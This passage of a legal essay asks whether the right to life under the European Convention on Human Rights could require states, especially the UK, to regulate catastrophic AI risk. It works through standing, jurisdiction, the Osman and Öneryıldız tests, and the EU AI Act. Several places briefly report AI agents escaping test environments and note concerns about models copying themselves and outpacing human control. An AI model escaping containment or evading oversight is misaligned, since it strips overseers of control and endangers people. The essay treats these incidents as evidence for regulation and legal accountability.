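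The requirement that applicants show a special need for protection is a severe problem for a claim about human extinction from AI, because extinction would threaten everyone equally. The result is perverse, since the more people a danger threatens, the harder it is for any of them to complain. The Court recognised part of this problem when it warned that defining victims too narrowly might leave people with no recourse to it, even against obvious failures by their government.

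The Court's solution was to let associations bring climate cases. An association must be lawfully established, be dedicated to defending the human rights of its members or others affected, and be genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any member would qualify as a victim. The Swiss association, which had more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73, met these conditions, and its complaint was the only one the Court decided on the merits.

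Several of the Court's reasons would also apply to AI. It described climate change as a common concern of humankind, with potentially irreversible effects and a heavy burden on future generations, who have no say in today's decisions. It also said that such litigation is complex and expensive. But the Court tied the exception to "this specific context", and in Cannavacciuolo it declined to extend it to associations complaining about toxic waste. An AI safety group would therefore need the Court to create a second exception soon after it refused to widen the first.

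A duty can exist even if the rules on standing limit who can enforce it. Another member state could also bring a case under Article 33, which does not require an individual victim. Governments rarely bring such cases, and one that had failed to regulate AI itself would have little reason to do so.

### A model built in the United States

Suppose a resident of Lisbon fears a model that a company is training in California. She cannot bring a Convention claim against the United States, because it is not a party. Nor can she bring one against Britain or France for failing to restrain their own developers. Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others (2024), which the Grand Chamber decided on the same day as KlimaSeniorinnen, rules that out. Six young Portuguese people had argued that greenhouse gases from all 33 states were harming them. The Court found that only Portugal had jurisdiction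 over them, because the other states' control over emissions that affected the applicants' interests did not amount to control over the applicants. Their complaint against Portugal also failed, because they had not first used the Portuguese courts.

Our Lisbon resident can bring a claim only against Portugal, which would answer that it does not control Californian companies. Switzerland made a similar argument in KlimaSeniorinnen about its small share of global emissions. The European Court of Human Rights replied that a state cannot excuse its own inaction by blaming other countries, even those outside the Convention. Applicants also did not have to prove that state action would have prevented the harm. It was enough that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

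This reply works better for some countries than for others. Every state emits greenhouse gases, and the climate treaties require each to act according to its own responsibilities and capabilities. No comparable treaty divides up responsibility for catastrophic AI risk, and a state with no major developer may have contributed almost nothing to it. Such a state, Portugal for example, could still control how companies sell and use AI on its territory and prepare for emergencies, but it is doubtful that this would have a real prospect of mitigating a global catastrophe. The argument is much stronger against Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, provided that the complainant is within Britain's jurisdiction.

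### The British climate challenge

Applicants must normally go through their national courts before applying to Strasbourg. A British climate case suggests what a domestic claim about AI might involve. The Global Legal Action Network's *Climate justice case with Good Law Project* describes a challenge to the UK government that the two legal campaign groups launched in November 2025. On 27 February 2026 they applied to the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the government has acted lawfully. They argue that gaps in the government's climate framework make its response so ineffective that it breaches the right to private and family life. The claimants are three civil society groups, including Save Hemsby Coastline, from a Norfolk village where erosion has destroyed homes. The campaigners submitted expert evidence with the claim and based their case on the Grand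 Chamber's climate judgments.

Lawyers could draft a similar claim about AI by identifying the gaps in the government's rules, pleading Articles 2 and 8, and submitting statements from scientists. But they would have no equivalent of Hemsby and could not rely on the climate exception for associations. Britain's Human Rights Act does not solve this problem, because it lets only people who would be victims under the Strasbourg rules rely on Convention rights.

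In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court noted that national judges may have considerably wider powers of review than it does. In the Urgenda case (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court relied on Articles 2 and 8 to uphold an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions, in a claim a foundation had brought on behalf of Dutch residents. It held that Article 2 also covers risks that may only materialise in the longer term. A claim about AI would probably have a better chance before judges who take that view, although the Dutch court also had a scientific consensus on climate change to rely on.

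### Should judges decide?

Even if someone had standing, a court might consider the subject unsuitable for judges. In Balmer-Schafroth, the Swiss government told the European Court of Human Rights that politicians alone bore moral and political responsibility for nuclear power. Swiss voters had approved a moratorium on nuclear power in 1990. The government argued that if courts had the last word on every such decision, "democratic political debate would become meaningless". Earlier in the case, Commission member Trechsel (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Mr. S. Trechsel*, had distinguished licensing a nuclear power station from ordinary permit disputes because it was a matter of national importance and heated public debate. In Athanassoglou, the Court itself said that each state should decide how best to regulate nuclear power through its democratic processes.

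AI policy raises the same concern, perhaps more acutely, because the technology changes so quickly that a judgment could be out of date by the time the Court delivers it. Arnfinn Bårdsen, a judge of the Court, wrote in *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that none of the Court's key judgments on digital technology yet concerned AI as such. He expects cases to emerge only after states have applied their own AI rules, and thinks states must take the lead. He named privacy, discrimination and elections among the rights and interests at stake, but not the right to life, although he called the possible list "virtually endless".

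In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that courts can complement but not replace the decisions of governments and legislatures, but it held that a policy which affects Convention rights is also a matter of law. Tim Eicke, the one judge who voted against the finding on Article 8, thought the majority had gone beyond the permissible limits of interpretation. Bårdsen is more open to development, and expects the Court to treat the Convention as a "living instrument", interpreted in light of present-day conditions, and to take account of any consensus that emerges in national and international law.

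His point about timing also has a limit, because if the Court could hear cases only about existing AI rules, a government could avoid scrutiny by making none. Judges could instead ask whether the government had properly assessed the danger and followed its own law, while leaving the choice of policy to the government. Judge Foighel made a similar distinction in his dissent in Balmer-Schafroth, where he said that the decision to use nuclear power belonged to the government but that a court could check whether a licence met the conditions set by law.

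People could also use such rights to obstruct useful projects. A duty to consider extinction risk could give residents who dislike a new data centre another ground for challenging it in court. Judging by nuclear power, many might try. The request to extend the Mühleberg plant's licence attracted more than 28,000 objections, 21,000 of them from Germany and Austria. In his dissent, Pettiti approvingly cited appeals that had led to the closure of power stations in Austria and kept the Superphénix reactor in France shut, but a supporter of nuclear energy could see those appeals as a warning.

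The strict rules on standing reduce this danger in Strasbourg, and the margin of appreciation lets governments choose between safeguards. Neither would necessarily prevent a long dispute in a national court with more generous standing rules. A claim that a government has no system for assessing advanced AI would be much less disruptive than a series of challenges to individual buildings, and would fit the framework duty better.

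### Extinction and present harms

Some critics think that concentrating on extinction would weaken human rights protection. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, accepts that the long-term risks of AI matter. But its *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* argues that speculation about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in most fields, draws attention and money away from harms that people already suffer. It particularly objects to multiplying a small probability of extinction by an enormous number of future lives, because the result outweighs any concern about people alive now.

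In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, compares AI executives with tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by asking for more evidence of harm. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies delay it by emphasising speculative dangers, which make present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small. Kayser-Bril notes that in September 2023 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated industry leaders' warning about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had agreed in the United States.

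That criticism is fair for voluntary rules, but Druzin and colleagues are asking for binding ones. The argument from Article 2 does not depend on counting future generations. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights said that states' Convention obligations extend to people currently alive and within their jurisdiction. A claimant would be asking the state to protect those people, which is a conventional human rights claim. But officials and judges have limited time, and the Osman test allows for the need to set priorities. A government that devoted most of its effort to preventing extinction could neglect people whom an automated system had already treated unlawfully.

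AlgorithmWatch also makes a point about evidence that is harder to answer. When researchers ask AI experts how likely an unprecedented development is, they collect personal judgments, not frequencies observed in repeated trials. A court looking for a "sufficiently ascertainable" threat to life would have good reason to be wary of these estimates. It would learn more from tests of what existing systems can do and from incidents in which developers have lost control of them.

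## Applying the tests to what states know and have done by 2026

A court applying Article 2 to catastrophic AI risk would have to decide how much the government knew about the danger and whether it had done enough. The United Kingdom has an unusually full public record on both questions. France is a useful comparison because it has a large developer, Mistral, and because EU law already regulates the most capable models.

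### What the British government knew

British ministers could not plausibly deny that they had been warned about the dangers of AI. In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park, where it signed a declaration with 27 other countries and the EU that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The government also founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

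Three years later, the AI Security Institute (2026) gave a more specific warning in a letter of 29 November 2026 briefing Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day, and the MP Liam Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. It believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), adds that the institute knew of "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

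Burnham was less guarded than his advisers. He told the MPs that AI which builds more capable AI without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes him as saying the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point". A claimant's lawyer would use that statement as key evidence of what the government knew.

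Parliament had been hearing similar warnings for at least a year. Its Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. Alton (2025), in *joint committee on human rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, describes chairing a session at which he quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats. In February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, members questioned the AI minister and executives from Meta and Microsoft about existential risk and other subjects. In October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quotes its chair, Byrne, describing their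 evidence as warnings about "catastrophic risks".

The government also knew that AI agents had escaped from test environments, because MPs wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask about one such incident, involving OpenAI (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### Comparison with the warning in Öneryıldız

The institute's letter resembles the 1991 report on the Istanbul rubbish tip in some legally relevant ways. In both cases, experts engaged by public authorities told officials about a danger before it caused a disaster. The British response was much more open, as Burnham published the letter the day after it was written and repeated its conclusion in Parliament, whereas three of the Turkish councils tried to have the 1991 report set aside.

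But the Turkish experts could inspect the slope, identify the gas and point to the homes below. The passages Burnham read out refer to "potentially significant consequences for harm" without explaining how anyone would die or giving a probability or location. A dangerous model might be running in California, or on thousands of computers around the world if its developer had released it for anyone to download. There is also no obvious equivalent of a gas-extraction system, since the institute doubts that existing safety techniques will be adequate.

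The lack of a probability estimate may matter least, since the Court did not rely on one in Öneryıldız. But the experts in that case could easily recognise the risk because the chemistry was well understood. A British claimant would need evidence that made the risk from AI easy to recognise too, such as tests in which a model evaded control and could have caused serious harm.

The risk of deliberate misuse is easier to prove than the risk of loss of control. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites a warning by the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, about hostile actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. A court would readily accept that a pathogen can kill, so the dispute would be about how much AI helps someone to make one.

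The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger still. Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. According to The Straits Times, the centre has said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. An attack that shut down hospitals could kill people, but it would fall far short of human extinction. The government therefore knows most specifically about dangers smaller than the one Druzin and colleagues emphasise.

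### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act's preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves, so EU governments had formally recorded these concerns by 2024.

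A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

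Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover any company that puts a model on the EU market, including American companies.

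This is much closer to the kind of regulation the European Court of Human Rights required in Öneryıldız. The main omission is licensing, since a company does not need the Commission's permission to train a powerful model or, in general, to release one. The company also does much of the risk assessment itself.

The Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market may be a larger gap. Some of the most worrying events, including the escapes from test environments, happen at that stage, and an AI system that improved itself would probably do so inside a laboratory. However, the Act requires providers to address systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of their models, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A test in which an agent reaches other people's computers arguably falls outside the exemption for that reason.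 The law is least clear for a model that a company uses internally and never sells.

A French claimant would have to bring the complaint against France, because the EU is not a party to the Convention. But only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions. In Bosphorus v. Ireland (2005), the Court held that it would presume that a state complies with the Convention when it merely carries out its obligations under EU law, unless the protection of rights is manifestly deficient. France could rely on that presumption for much of AI regulation, but less easily for emergency planning and national security, where it makes its own decisions.

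### What the UK has done

Britain has no equivalent of these rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The AI Security Institute has considerable expertise but relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it can test a model before release, learn about incidents or get a company to act when they disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of controls on models that companies use internally and of a power to halt deployment. It recommended several measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

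In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme, the government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. By April 2026 ministers were instead emphasising regulation at the point of use. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that nearly all AI systems should be regulated where people use them. This makes sense for a chatbot that gives medical advice, which a health regulator can supervise, but it does little about a model that could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

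Policy shifted again in the autumn. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government began planning for major incidents involving AI agents and said it would explore how organisations could report near misses. But the AI Security Institute wrote on the same day, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

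On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people would retain control of AI and independent experts could check developers' safety work. The government's main legislative proposal, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would tighten security rules for likely targets of attack, such as health, energy and water services, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill largely leaves out developers' own conduct for now, but the government is considering whether to strengthen it to deal with loss of control.

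Ministers have rejected more drastic proposals. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI in the UK. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers supported the bill, including 15 former ministers, and that the government said it was not the right approach. The government also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous models. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

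Neither refusal would breach Article 2 by itself, because the margin of appreciation lets a state choose between measures. The objection to the kill switch is partly persuasive, since most leading developers are based in the United States and China, but it is a weaker reason for leaving companies in Britain unregulated. After KlimaSeniorinnen, a court would ask whether a measure had a real prospect of reducing the harm, even if other countries did nothing.

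### The Joint Committee's report

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which completed its inquiry in September. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the existing law as patchy and confused. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. It also wanted to move responsibility towards the companies best able to prevent harm. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts twenty recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and the organisations that use their systems.

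The committee concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, with examples including sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. The report is therefore better evidence that British AI law has gaps than that Article 2 requires Parliament to fill them. A duty to assess models before release could help protect both these rights and the right to life, but a regulator designed to deal with discrimination and data protection would not necessarily have the skills to judge whether a model might escape control.

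The government should have responded by 14 November. On 1 December, campaigners complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that it had not. A late reply to a committee would not help the government show a court that it had considered the alternatives carefully, though such a delay is not a human rights violation.

### The Framework Convention on AI

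The same campaigners want the UK to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is separate from the European Convention on Human Rights. The UK signed the treaty the day it opened for signature in September 2024 but had not ratified it when the campaigners wrote to Burnham in November 2026.

Ratification might change less than they hope. A state that joins must address the risks that private companies' AI poses to human rights, but it can do so either by applying the treaty's obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must also have procedures for assessing and reducing risks, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban, but the treaty does not require a licensing system. The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human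 rights, democracy or the rule of law.

People cannot complain to the European Court of Human Rights that a state has breached the Framework Convention. The Court could still use the treaty to interpret Article 2. In Demir and Baykara v. Turkey (2008), a case about trade unions, the Grand Chamber held that it could take account of treaties that the respondent state had not ratified. But judges would struggle to derive a precise duty to regulate developers from a treaty that leaves governments so much choice.

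### The Osman test applied to the UK

For the operational duty, an element is "met" below if a claimant could probably prove it against the UK.

The knowledge test is met because Burnham received the institute's warning, published it and repeated it to MPs. The government could dispute how serious the risk was, but it could not deny knowing about it.

There is arguably a real risk to life. The institute's opinion suggests that the threat is genuine, but the opinion is uncertain, which makes it hard to call the threat "sufficiently ascertainable", as KlimaSeniorinnen requires. A claim based on the risk from biological weapons would have a better chance than one based on loss of control.

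The risk of losing control of AI does not yet meet the immediacy test. In Istanbul, the methane, the slope and the homes were already there, whereas the institute is worried about what could happen if AI continues on its current course, and particularly about systems much more capable than today's. This assessment could change quickly if a company built a model that improved itself without human involvement. Immediacy is already arguable for an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, given the two-year warning.

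It is arguable whether the people at risk from AI are among those the state must protect. Even in the cases that protect society in general, such as those about prisoners on leave, the authorities were dealing with particular dangerous people. With AI, they would have no such person to watch, and perhaps no particular model either.

*A failure to take reasonable measures* is arguable. The government has tested models, paid for cyber defences and begun planning for emergencies. The Osman test covers what the authorities did within their powers, and Parliament has given British officials no general power to inspect a frontier model or stop its release. It would therefore be difficult to fault them under the operational duty for not doing so. The absence of those powers falls under the framework duty.

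A claim about loss of control would therefore fail at present, since the claimant has to prove every element.

### The framework duty applied to the UK

The framework duty gives a claimant more grounds for argument. Here "met" means that the UK has probably complied, except on the threshold question of whether the duty applies.

It is arguable that frontier AI development is a dangerous activity. Most uses of AI are harmless, and experts disagree about the worst dangers of the most advanced models, but the government's own language supports treating frontier development as a special case. Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", a warning ministers do not usually need to give ordinary software companies. If a court found that frontier development was not a dangerous activity, the rest of the argument under Öneryıldız would fail.

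The UK meets the duty to assess the danger, for now. After *Cannavacciuolo*, this is the duty a court would be most likely to impose, and the AI Security Institute is a serious attempt to fulfil it. But developers give the Institute access to their models voluntarily. If a major developer stopped cooperating and the government did nothing, the UK could fall below the standard.

Britain does not meet the test for licensing, security and supervision. No British law requires a frontier developer to obtain a licence, prove that it can contain a model or admit safety inspectors. The government could argue that voluntary testing is a legitimate alternative within its margin of appreciation. That argument is hard to accept, because in *Öneryıldız* the Court expected regulations that bind the people running a dangerous activity, and a developer that ignores the institute's advice faces no penalty.

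The requirement for procedures to find faults and errors is unmet. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting and poor protection for whistleblowers. Ministers are looking at near-miss reporting but have not yet introduced it. They would struggle to call such a duty a disproportionate burden, since companies that sell the same models in the EU must already report serious incidents there.

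Whether the government has met its duty to inform the public is arguable. It published the institute's letter promptly. But it can tell people only what it knows, and developers control much of the evidence. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

The duty to investigate deaths does not yet arise, but a court would consider how long the government had taken to act on its other duties. Italy let its toxic waste problem continue for decades, whereas Britain has had about three years since Bletchley to respond to a technology that keeps changing. Judges might well allow Britain more time. But Burnham has made a long delay harder to defend by telling MPs that "the decisive decisions" will have to be taken during Britain's G20 presidency.
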